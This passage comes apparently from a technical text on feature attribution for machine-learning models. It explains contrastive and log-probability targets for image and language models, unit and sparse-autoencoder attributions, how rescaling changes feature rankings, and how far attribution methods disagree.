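Similarity to the explicand's own embedding answers only one question. Lin and colleagues want to ask others, such as which pixels make a photograph resemble pictures of dogs. They also object that the label-free scores may reward a pixel for moving the embedding away from meaningless noise. Their method, COCOA, uses two sets of examples. The corpus contains the examples of interest, and the foil contains the alternatives. Writing s(x, x′) for the cosine similarity between two embeddings, the target is

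γ(x) = average of s(x, c) over the corpus − average of s(x, v) over the foil.

The foil is part of this target, so it is separate from the reference.

Lin and colleagues show that this target is a dot product with one fixed vector. Let u(x) be the embedding of x scaled to length 1. A cosine similarity is the dot product of two such unit vectors, so u(x) appears in every term of both averages and we can factor it out:

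γ(x) = u(x)·w, where w = (average of u over the corpus) − (average of u over the foil).

The vector w points from the foil's average towards the corpus's average. For example, suppose the corpus has unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the foil has (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The averages are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.9), so w is (0.5, −0.5). The vector that both sets share cancels out. An explicand at (0.8, 0.6) has a target value of 0.1 and a reference at (0.6, 0.8) has −0.1, so complete scores sum to the difference, 0.2. A feature gets a high score if it turns the embedding towards w.

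Averaging over the corpus also weights each group by its size. With a corpus of 90 dogs and 10 wolves, the attributions therefore mostly explain resemblance to dogs.

### Testing the embedding targets

Lin and colleagues compared four targets: cosine similarity to the explicand, that similarity minus similarity to a foil, similarity to a corpus, and COCOA's full contrast. They used three encoders. Two were trained without labels, SimCLR on ImageNet photographs and SimSiam on small CIFAR-10 images. The third was the second-to-last layer of a ResNet classifier trained to detect abnormal bone and joint X-rays in the MURA dataset. They scored the pixels with integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and RISE, the random-mask method that RELAX adapts.

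The deletion test replaces pixels with blurred ones, starting with the highest-scoring, and a lower area under the resulting curve is better. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and a higher area is better. Lin and colleagues measured two quantities along these curves. The first was contrastive corpus similarity with the same corpus and foil, which is exactly what COCOA is designed to explain. COCOA did best on this measure in every setting, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising.

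The second measure was the probability of the corpus's class, usually from a linear classifier that takes the embedding as input. The table shows this measure for integrated gradients when the explicands belong to the corpus's class. "Label-free" here means cosine similarity to the explicand.

| Data | Test | Label-free | COCOA | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.362 | 0.422 | 0.269 |
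| ImageNet | Deletion | 0.136 | 0.119 | 0.268 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertion | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.329 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deletion | 0.249 | 0.230 | 0.329 |
| MURA | Insertion | 0.631 | 0.807 | 0.624 |
| MURA | Deletion | 0.513 | 0.330 | 0.629 |

COCOA's largest gain was on the X-rays, where the label-free scores did no better than random ones on insertion. Its insertion result on CIFAR-10 was slightly worse, but the confidence intervals overlapped. With RISE, COCOA had better insertion results on all three datasets.

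Class probability is a more independent measure than COCOA's own target, but it still favours COCOA. The corpus identifies the class that the test measures, and the label-free target doesn't use this information. The advantage is clearest when the explicand and the corpus belong to different classes. In that case, insertion with integrated gradients on MURA gave 0.394 for the label-free target, 0.406 for random scores and 0.647 for COCOA. The label-free scores explain a different quantity, so this result is stronger evidence that the choice of target matters than that those scores are flawed.

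A corpus can also consist of text. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, places both in one embedding space, so a caption such as "This is a photo of a bicycle" can replace a set of bicycle pictures. In a photograph with a bicycle and a car, Lin and colleagues highlighted either one by changing the caption. Their few chosen pictures illustrate the method but don't measure how often it works. Lin and colleagues warn that COCOA can't explain resemblance to a corpus the model has learned nothing about.

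### Three targets for generated text

A language model calculates a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Many systems pick the token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts. The common targets for attribution differ in how much access to the model they need and in where this randomness enters.

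| Target | Access to the model | Effect of random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a fixed text | Probabilities of chosen tokens | Only decides which text to explain |
| One next token compared with another | Logits of the two tokens | None |
| Similarity between two generated texts | Generated text only | Can change the target on every run |

Gradient-based methods also work for the first two targets if the user has the model's weights. They don't work for the third, because picking a token is a discrete step that has no useful gradient.

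### The log-probability of a fixed text

Let y be the text that the model produced for the original prompt, with ℓ tokens. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, define the target for an altered prompt x as

γ(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

The model calculates how probable the original text would have been after the altered prompt, without generating new text. Suppose the text has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and removing a sentence from the prompt changes these to 0.1 and 0.5. The average log-probability falls from −0.46 to −1.50, so the sentence's score when removed by itself is 1.04.

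Linearity lets a user explain each output token separately and then average the scores. Each explanation holds the earlier output tokens fixed, and these can supply information that would otherwise come from the prompt. If the model writes "New York", the word "New" already makes "York" likely, so the prompt may get little credit for "York" even if it mentions the city.

A service that returns probabilities only for the tokens it generates is not enough to explain this target, because changing the prompt may change those tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also bases its token scores on the conditional probabilities of the response, and applies them to eight models and seven prompts. It reports that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generate text less effectively than newer models such as Llama, but seven prompts are too few to generalize about how models differ.

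### One token rather than another

The log-probability of a token mixes many kinds of evidence. After "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" makes an "-ing" form likely, but that doesn't explain why a model continues with "barking" rather than "crying". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore explain the difference between two logits:

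γ(x) = q(target token | x) − q(foil token | x).

This difference is the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so the rest of the vocabulary doesn't affect it. In GPT-2, "dog" raised the difference when the foil was "crying", and "stop" raised it when the foil was "walking".

They applied this target to three methods. Erasure sets one token's embedding to zero and records the change, and gradient-times-input works as before. Both are linear in the output being explained, so the contrastive score is the score for the target token minus the score for the foil. The third method sums the absolute values of a token's gradient, so its scores have no sign. It isn't linear, so one must subtract the foil's gradient from the target's before taking absolute values.

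Yin and Neubig tested the scores on sentences where grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They used 12 sets of such sentences with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and checked whether the word that determines the correct form had a high score. Contrastive scores generally identified this word better than ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. The test assumes that the models rely on the same words as a grammarian would, so if a model picks the right form for some other reason, a faithful explanation will do badly on it.

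In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With gradient-times-input, accuracy was 64.0% for ordinary scores and 65.6% for contrastive ones; with erasure, it was 63.1% and 64.6%. Yin and Neubig describe the improvements from ordinary to contrastive scores as statistically significant, but they amount to 13 and 12 more correct answers out of 800, so the practical benefit was small.

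They also grouped the foils for a given target word by calculating contrastive scores against the 10,000 most common tokens and putting foils with similar scores together. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns, which suggests that GPT-2 uses similar context to rule them out.

### Similarity between generated texts

Many commercial models return only text, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues run the model on each altered prompt and measure how similar the new output is to the original output. Their measures include the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts and BERTScore, which compares the texts using BERT, an older language model. These scores depend on how a second model embeds the text. If that model gives "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" nearly the same embedding, the explanation will miss whatever in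 the prompt caused the "not".

Random sampling creates a further problem, since two runs on the same prompt may differ. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) handles this by generating a set of responses to the original prompt and another to a prompt in which a similar word, such as a synonym, replaces one of the originals. Its example code uses 40 responses per prompt. It compares the two sets with the energy distance

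2·E[d(X, Y)] − E[d(X, X′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)],

where X and X′ are responses to the original prompt, Y and Y′ are responses to the altered one, and d is the cosine distance between their embeddings, 1 minus their cosine similarity.

Suppose the model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the distance between the two answers is 1. If changing a word has no effect, a response to the original prompt and a response to the changed prompt will still differ half the time, but the energy distance is 2·0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the change makes the model always answer "yes", the energy distance is 2·0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. With only 40 responses to each prompt, the estimate for the change that has no effect averages 0.025 instead of 0, so small scores may be noise.

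With cosine distance, this formula equals the squared length of the difference between the average unit embeddings of the two sets. That difference is COCOA's vector w, with the original responses as the corpus and the altered ones as the foil. The measure therefore detects a change in the average embedding but can miss a change in how much the responses vary. It also can't show whether a word made a particular answer more or less likely, because it has no sign.

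Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their targets on news summaries and on questions about short passages. Scores based on log-probabilities ranked the parts of the input noticeably differently from scores based on text similarity. The log-probability scores still did well when the researchers removed the highest-scoring text and measured the effect with other targets, so they recommend log-probabilities where they are available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore came closest to log-probabilities. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, more people thought the BERTScore explanations were faithful to the model than thought so of the log-probability explanations. The participants saw an article, its summary and the highlighted text, so they could judge whether an explanation was plausible but had no direct way to check what the model had used.

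### Sentences, words and video frames

The user also has to choose the players. Scoring every token of a long document requires many runs and gives a list that is hard to read. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first score whole sentences, then split the most important ones into phrases or words. ContextCite, an earlier method, fits a linear model with one weight per sentence. *TokenShapley* (2025) describes this approach as too computationally intensive to repeat for single tokens. *TokenSHAP* (2024) keeps tokens as players and estimates their Shapley values by random sampling, which adds sampling error to any randomness in the generated text.

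When a model takes several kinds of input, the players can come from all of those inputs. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The target was the logit of the correct answer's letter, and the players were whole video frames and single words. They replaced absent frames with black ones and absent words with spaces. They estimated Shapley values for 50 to 60 questions from each of four datasets, then added up the absolute scores for the video, the question and the answer choices.

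Pollard and Wray ran FrozenBiLM, an early model, with ten frames. On one dataset, the video accounted for 9% of the total contribution, the question for 33% and the answer choices for 58%. Video had less than an equal share in every model except VideoLLaMA3, the newest, which received up to 180 frames. Adding more answer choices increased the video's contribution.

They conclude that the models underuse video, but the averages per frame are weaker evidence for this than the totals. Neighbouring frames often show the same thing, and if any one of 100 frames is enough to answer a question, each gets only a hundredth of the credit, however much the model depends on the video. The totals can overstate the share of a video with many frames, because adding absolute values also adds up the estimation errors. Treating the whole video as one player would avoid both problems.

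### A unit as the target, and units as players

The methods can explain an internal unit, such as a neuron, by taking its activation as the target and the input features as the players. The scores then show which parts of the input made the unit active. The methods can also take the model's output as the target and the units in a layer as the players, in which case the scores show which units produced the output.

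Suppose a network computes the loan model with three hidden units, a = x₁, b = x₃ and c = x₂·x₃, and returns z = a + 4b + 3c. If the target is unit c, the features x₁, x₂ and x₃ score 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If the target is z and the players are the units, a, b and c score 1, 4 and 3. Unit c gets all 3 joint points, which the methods had to split between x₂ and x₃ when the features were the players.

Conductance connects the two views. It moves the input along the straight line of integrated gradients and follows each unit's activation hⱼ(α) as the input changes. The unit's score is

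∫₀¹ (∂γ/∂hⱼ) · hⱼ′(α) dα,

where hⱼ′(α) is the speed at which the activation changes. By the chain rule, this speed is a sum of one part for each input feature, so every unit's score can also be divided among the features.

| | Unit a | Unit b | Unit c | Feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Unit's score | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

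Each row adds up to one feature's integrated-gradients score, and each column adds up to one unit's conductance. The units' scores are complete only if everything that reaches the output passes through those units, because the scores omit the share of any connection that bypasses the layer.

### Patching and gradients inside a network

Activation patching is a removal-based method for units. It runs the model on the explicand, replaces one unit's activation with its value for the reference, and records the change in the target. This takes at least one run per unit, which is slow for a large model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) describes attribution patching as an efficient gradient-based approximation. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between a unit's two activations by the derivative of the target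 with respect to that unit. One backward pass provides these derivatives for every unit.

Like gradient-times-input, the approximation can miss an effect, because the derivative at the explicand can be zero even when replacing the activation would change the output. Using the average derivative between the two activations instead gives the correct effect of changing one unit, but there is more than one way to take this average when several units matter.

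A different output, b·c, uses the same units b = x₃ and c = x₂·x₃. Both units and the output rise from 0 to 1 between the reference and the explicand. When the input is a fraction α of the way along the straight line between them, b equals α but c equals α².

| Method | Unit b | Unit c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution patching, derivative at the explicand | 1 | 1 | 2 |
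| Integrated gradients, straight line between the activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Average derivative along the input's line, times the total change | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Patching either unit alone loses the whole output, so the first two methods count the joint effect twice. Integrated gradients and conductance both satisfy completeness but follow different paths. Conductance uses only activations that the network produces for inputs on the line between the baseline and the input, while integrated gradients follows a straight line between activations, which may pass through combinations that no input produces. The last method combines attribution patching with integrated gradients and is convenient because it needs only a series of ordinary backward passes. It doesn't satisfy completeness, because it ignores the different rates at which the units change. Knowing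 that someone used integrated gradients on a network's units is therefore not enough to determine the scores.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ h₀ + Σₖ aₖ·dₖ.

Each dₖ is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and its strength aₖ is zero for most inputs. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable topics or properties. The strengths can serve as players, like any other units. However, the sum only approximates h, so complete scores for the model's output must include a score for the part of h that the autoencoder leaves out.

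Xie and Al-Moubayed used sentences from film reviews to score the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder for the eighth of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. To avoid the problem of the missing part, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and explained the probe's output instead. A linear probe was right for 76% of sentences in a validation set, and a small neural network that used only 116 of the features was right for 74%.

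For the linear probe, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the change from the reference all give feature k the score wₖ(aₖ − āₖ), where wₖ is the probe's weight, aₖ is the feature's strength in the sentence, and āₖ, the reference, is its average strength over 100 training sentences. An inactive feature can therefore have a non-zero score. If its weight is 2 and its average strength is 0.1, it scores −0.2, whereas with a reference of zero it would score 0. The methods can differ for the neural-network probe because it isn't linear. Its SHAP scores came from Deep SHAP, which doesn't guarantee exact Shapley values.

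These scores describe which features the probe uses, and GPT-2 may use different ones to predict the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore compared the scores with the effect of changing each feature on GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful". A poor match could mean either that the attribution method failed or that the probe and GPT-2 rely on different features. Using GPT-2's logit difference as the explanation target would remove this ambiguity.

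## Does changing the scale or contrast of the target change the ranking?

Log-odds of 8 and a probability of 0.9997 describe the same prediction for the loan applicant, and a lender who ranks applicants by either number gets the same order. But switching from log-odds to probability can change the ranking of the applicant's features, and so can comparing the prediction with another class or another person.

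### The loan model on both scales

The reference applicant has log-odds of 0, which is a probability of 0.5.

| Target | Method | x₁ (history with the bank) | x₂ (no other debts) | x₃ (steady income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Both | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Probability | Shapley value | 0.118 | 0.005 | 0.377 |
| Probability | Integrated gradients | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.370 |

With both methods, feature 2 ranks above feature 1 for the log-odds but below it for the probability. The methods give the same attribution values for the log-odds but different values for the probability, because the probability is not a multilinear function of the features.

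The cause is the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns log-odds into a probability. Its slope is p(1 − p), so the curve is steepest at p = 0.5 and flattens, or saturates, near 0 and 1. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the probability, while raising them from 7 to 8 adds only 0.0006. Feature 2 contributes nothing until income is present, when the probability is already at least 0.982, so its 3 points of log-odds can add at most 0.017. Feature 1 has only 1 point to add, but in half of the orders it comes before income, where the curve is steep.

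Integrated gradients gives feature 2 about ten times as much credit as the Shapley value does. Income and freedom from debt grow together along the straight line, so their joint term starts to contribute while the probability is still rising, but too late to put feature 2 ahead of feature 1. The derivative of z with respect to x₂ is 3α, which doesn't exceed feature 1's derivative of 1 until a third of the way along the line. By then the probability has reached 0.88 and made about three-quarters of its rise.

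The order on the probability scale therefore depends on the starting log-odds. Suppose the lender moves to a riskier market, where the same model returns z − 4. The log-odds scores don't change, because the constant cancels. But the probability now runs from 0.018 to 0.982, and its Shapley values are (0.063, 0.159, 0.742), so feature 2 ranks above feature 1 again.

With the log-probability, the ranking also depends on whether we explain repayment or default. The log-probability of the actual outcome is minus the log loss, and its scores give feature 1 the larger effect for an applicant who repays but feature 2 the larger effect for one who defaults. This happens because the logarithm of p levels off as p approaches 1 but not as it approaches 0. With log-odds or probabilities, switching from repayment to default only reverses the signs of the scores.

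### When the order survives

For any two features i and j, rearranging the Shapley formula gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ_S w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})],

where the sum runs over the subsets S that contain neither feature. The weight w(S) = |S|! · (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! is always positive. Suppose feature i adds at least as much as feature j to every such subset. No bracket is then negative, and an increasing rescaling can't make one negative, because it never reverses the order of two values. With a single reference, feature i's Shapley value therefore stays at or above feature j's on every increasing scale.

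Income meets this condition against both other features, so it ranks first on any such scale. Neither feature 1 nor feature 2 meets it against the other. With no other features present, feature 1 gives log-odds of 1 and feature 2 gives 0. With income present, feature 1 gives 5 and feature 2 gives 7. Each comparison has weight 1/2, so feature 2 leads by (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the differences (feature 2 minus feature 1) are −0.231 and 0.006, so feature 1 leads by 0.113.

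If the log-odds are a sum of separate terms, the condition always holds in one direction. For x₁ + 1.5·x₂ + 5.5·x₃, which has the same log-odds scores as the loan model, the Shapley values for the probability are (0.095, 0.139, 0.265). The order is the same, but the differences are smaller. The guarantee covers only the signed scores. With three or more features, a ranking by absolute size can still change, because a one-point fall and a one-point rise in the log-odds may change the probability by different amounts.

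Integrated gradients preserves more when the log-odds are linear, because switching from log-odds to probability multiplies every feature's score by the same number. The derivative of the probability with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)·wᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient, and the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature at each point on the line. The shared multiplier is the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds. In the additive model it is about 0.0625, and the probability scores are (0.062, 0.094, 0.344).

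The extension of Deep SHAP to a series of models applies the same multiplication to Shapley values. With a single reference, the multiplication can't change the order of one explicand's features. For the loan model, it would leave feature 2 ahead of feature 1, which is the wrong order for the probability. The order over a whole dataset can still change, because each explicand has its own multiplier. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), which introduced the extension, rescales TreeSHAP's log-odds scores in this way and finds that plots for many explicands order the important features differently on the two scales.

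### Averaging over many references

When the reference is a population, a feature's score can have different signs on the log-odds and probability scales, even if the log-odds are linear. Suppose a model has one feature, our applicant's log-odds are 1.9, and the reference population is two people with log-odds of 0 and 4. The population average is 2, so the feature scores −0.1 on the log-odds scale. The two people's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741. Our applicant's is 0.870, so the feature scores +0.129 on the probability scale. The applicant's difference from each person has the same sign on both scales, but the sigmoid shrinks the difference from the person with log-odds of 4 far more.

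Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study this effect with two independent, normally distributed features. For someone exactly average in both, each feature scores zero for the log-odds but above zero for the probability if the average log-odds are positive. When a feature is absent, the method averages the probability over many possible values, which pulls the result towards 1/2. Fixing the feature at its actual value, even an average one, removes some of that spread. The probability scale can therefore favour a feature that varies widely over one that varies little, even when they have equal coefficients and are equally far from their means.

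Kumar and Chandran measured how often this matters by simulating a million people. They set the standard deviations of the two features' contributions to the log-odds at 2 and 1. With average log-odds of 0, the signs on the two scales disagreed in 6.5% of cases and the most important feature differed in 3.5%. With average log-odds of 1, these figures rose to 10.7% and 5.5%. When they made both contributions a hundred times smaller, the scales almost never disagreed, because the sigmoid is nearly straight over a short range.

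Changing the scale can change which feature ranks first when large effects are rare. The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses a model whose log-odds rise by 1 if feature A is positive and by 100 if feature B exceeds 1.5. Both features have a standard normal distribution. For an input where both are zero, the marginal Shapley values of A and B are −0.5 and about −6.7 on the log-odds scale, but −0.11 and −0.03 on the probability scale. Only 7% of references have B above 1.5. In each comparison with one of them, B accounts for a difference of 100 in log-odds but at most 0.5 in probability.

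### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier with more than two classes usually computes a logit q_c for each class c and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = e^(q_c) / Σₖ e^(qₖ).

This creates a problem for anyone who explains a single logit, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out. If we add any function g(x) to every logit, the numerator and the denominator are both multiplied by e^(g(x)), which cancels. Every probability stays the same for every input. The scores for the single logit do not, because by linearity

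φᵢ(q_c + g) = φᵢ(q_c) + φᵢ(g),

and g can be anything.

The loan model can be written with one logit for repayment and another for default. Each applicant's probabilities are the same in all the versions below.

| Repayment logit | Default logit | Scores for the repayment logit |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | (1, 1.5, 5.5) |
| 0 | −z | (0, 0, 0) |
| z − 6·x₁ | −6·x₁ | (−5, 1.5, 5.5) |

The scores for the difference between two logits don't depend on g, because φᵢ(g) appears in the scores of both logits and cancels when we subtract. In every row, the repayment logit minus the default logit is z, so the scores for the difference are (1, 1.5, 5.5). Scores for a probability or log-probability don't change either, because those targets are the same functions in all three versions.

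Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered an image classifier in this way. Its outputs and the heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmaps based on logits were strongly distorted. Such tampering requires access to the model, but the same ambiguity could arise without it, since the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not determine g.

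Single-logit heatmaps of ordinary classifiers nevertheless tend to look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also roughly model what images of each class look like. When they trained networks on small photographs with a penalty that improved this implicit model, the gradients became more structured and explanatory. Making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. A clear heatmap for the "cat" logit may therefore show what the network has learned is typical of cat pictures, which is different from what makes it choose "cat" over "dog". For testing heatmaps by deleting pixels, they recommend measuring changes in probabilities or accuracy rather than in logits.

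The single logit remains a common target. Sarpong and Commey use it for multi-class models throughout their 2026 survey. Binary models with one output don't have this problem, because their log-odds are already a difference between two logits.

### Contrasting one class with others

Evidence that two classes share cancels when we explain the difference between their logits, as it does in contrasts between next tokens. Suppose floppy ears add 5 to a network's logit for "beagle" and 4 to its logit for "foxhound", while long legs add 1 to "beagle" and 3 to "foxhound". Ears matter more than legs when we explain the "beagle" logit alone. When we subtract the "foxhound" logit from it, ears score 1 and legs score −2, so legs matter more and count against "beagle".

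In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) found this pattern in a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They used integrated gradients to score ten visual concepts, extracted by an algorithm from the network's activations, and split each score into its effects on the logits of the two classes being compared. The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and for this pair several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled. It confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair more concepts clearly favoured "beagle". Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts that ranked highest in the contrast changed the difference between the logits more than removing random concepts did.

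A contrast can also include all the other classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested a method that Wang and Wang had proposed in 2022. From the score for class t, it subtracts a weighted average of the scores for the other classes:

φᵢ(q_t) − Σₛ αₛ·φᵢ(qₛ), where αₛ = pₛ / (1 − p_t).

If the probabilities are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the contrast for "cat" gives dog a weight of 2/3 and fox a weight of 1/3. The weights sum to 1, so adding g to every logit does not change the contrast.

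For plain gradients, this formula is the gradient of log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), the log-odds of class t against all the others. The gradient of the probability p_t is this gradient multiplied by p_t(1 − p_t), so a single gradient ranks the features the same way on both scales. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because the multiplier changes along the path.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the original tests with their own code. One test used bird photographs for which the network gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. On average, the second species had 29% of the combined probability of the top two. They then blurred everything except the regions that scored positively for the second species. With Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer, the second species' share rose to 46% with ordinary scores and 76% with contrastive ones. The test measures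 competition between two classes, which is what contrastive scores target, so it is weak evidence about which scores are better for other questions.

### A foil in the target or in the reference

The choice of reference can also introduce a contrast. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) interpret Shapley scores as explaining a prediction in contrast to the chosen references. This is easy to confuse with a contrast in the target because the same question can suggest either. For Pliatsika's student with a B+, we could use A− students as the reference or make "the grade is an A−" the target.

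We can illustrate the difference with invented marks. The final mark is the average of an exam and coursework. Marks from 85 to 89 earn a B+, 90 to 93 an A−, and 94 or more an A. Our student has 80 in the exam and 92 in coursework, an average of 86. The reference could be an A− student with 96 and 86, who averages 91, or an ordinary student with 70 in both.

| Reference | Target | Exam | Coursework |
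|---|---|---|---|
| A− student | Final mark | −8 | +3 |
| A− student | 1 if the grade is A− | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| A− student | 1 if the grade is A− or higher | −1 | 0 |
| Ordinary student | Final mark | +5 | +11 |
| Ordinary student | 1 if the grade is A− or higher | 0 | 0 |

When the foil is only in the reference, the scores explain the 5-point gap, and coursework narrows it. In the second row, coursework counts against the student because combining the A− student's exam with our student's better coursework gives 94, which is an A, not an A−. The third row avoids this by counting higher grades as successes, and the exam then accounts for all of the failure to reach an A−. In the last row, the foil is only in the target, and the scores are all zero because no mixture of our student's marks with the ordinary student's reaches 90. A foil in the target therefore needs references that let at least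 some mixtures produce the alternative outcome.

Pliatsika demonstrates the effect with artificial data about auditions for a survival show, but changes the reference and the target together. A woman gets the outcome "no" and wants to know why it wasn't "maybe". With SHAP's default settings, muscle mass is the most important feature. With "maybe" as the target and only "maybe" contestants as references, muscle mass contributes nothing and gender matters most. The rules used to generate the data suggest that the new reference alone removed the credit for muscle mass. She and all the "maybe" contestants have a muscle mass between 50 and 100, so swapping her value for one of theirs never changes the outcome. Every mixture of her values and theirs also results in "no" or "maybe", so using "no" as the target would have given the same scores with opposite signs.

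### Which scale suits which question

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that people actually use. For a lender that accepts or rejects applicants, that output is the decision. If the lender estimates losses, the probability is more suitable, because its scores convert directly into money. On a loan where a default costs 10,000 dollars, the applicant's three advantages reduce the expected loss by 4,997 dollars. The Shapley values attribute about 1,176 dollars of this reduction to history, 50 to freedom from debt and 3,771 to income.

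Log-odds suit questions about the strength of evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. One commenter in a GitHub discussion of SHAP compares this to adding bits of information, but admits that people find a 10% change in probability easier to grasp. Log-odds are also useful for rare outcomes. A finding that raises the risk of a disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 adds only 0.009 to the probability, which looks negligible beside changes in probabilities near 1/2, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds.

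For classifiers with many classes, advice conflicts on whether to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities, since networks with identical probabilities can have different logits. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that use the gradient at a single input, because the probability's gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse in its tests: methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits.

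Both sides of this dispute compare probabilities with single logits. The log-odds of one class against all the others avoid the main drawback of each, since they don't flatten as the probability approaches 1 and don't change when the same function is added to every logit. If the question is about one class versus a particular alternative, the difference between their logits has the same advantages.

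## How far do methods agree on real models?

People who run two attribution methods on the same prediction often change the reference, the removal rule or even the target without noticing. The scores often conflict, and the size of the conflict doesn't show whether either method is wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the best-known measurements of these conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed practitioners, compared six methods on four datasets, and asked practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations.

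### Six measures of agreement

Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To judge whether two explanations disagreed, they checked for different top features, a different order among the top features, opposite signs, or a different order for two features of interest, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, so the six measures use the sizes of the scores only to rank features.

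The table applies these measures to two invented explanations, (5, 3, −2, 1) and (−4, 2, −3, 1), of a model with four features. Features are ranked by absolute score, and the first four measures use the top three (k = 3).

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both explanations include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both include in the same position | 1/3 |
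| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both include with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6·Σδ²/(n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 5/6 |

One pair of explanations can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The measures also have different chance levels. On average, two random rankings of d features share k/d of their top k features and have the same feature in 1/d of the top k positions. For the top 5 of 7 features, this gives an average feature agreement of 0.71 and an average rank agreement of 0.14.

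### What the comparison found

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Their models were small by current standards. The main one was a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants to predict the risk category assigned by COMPAS, a commercial scoring system.

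For that network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but these two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity to small changes, while the second measures contributions relative to a reference, so the disagreement doesn't show an error.

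On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, about a quarter of the text. That is low, but random rankings would give only about 0.02. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had 0.001. Comparing the methods by these two correlations isn't fair, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches and the other two scored single pixels.

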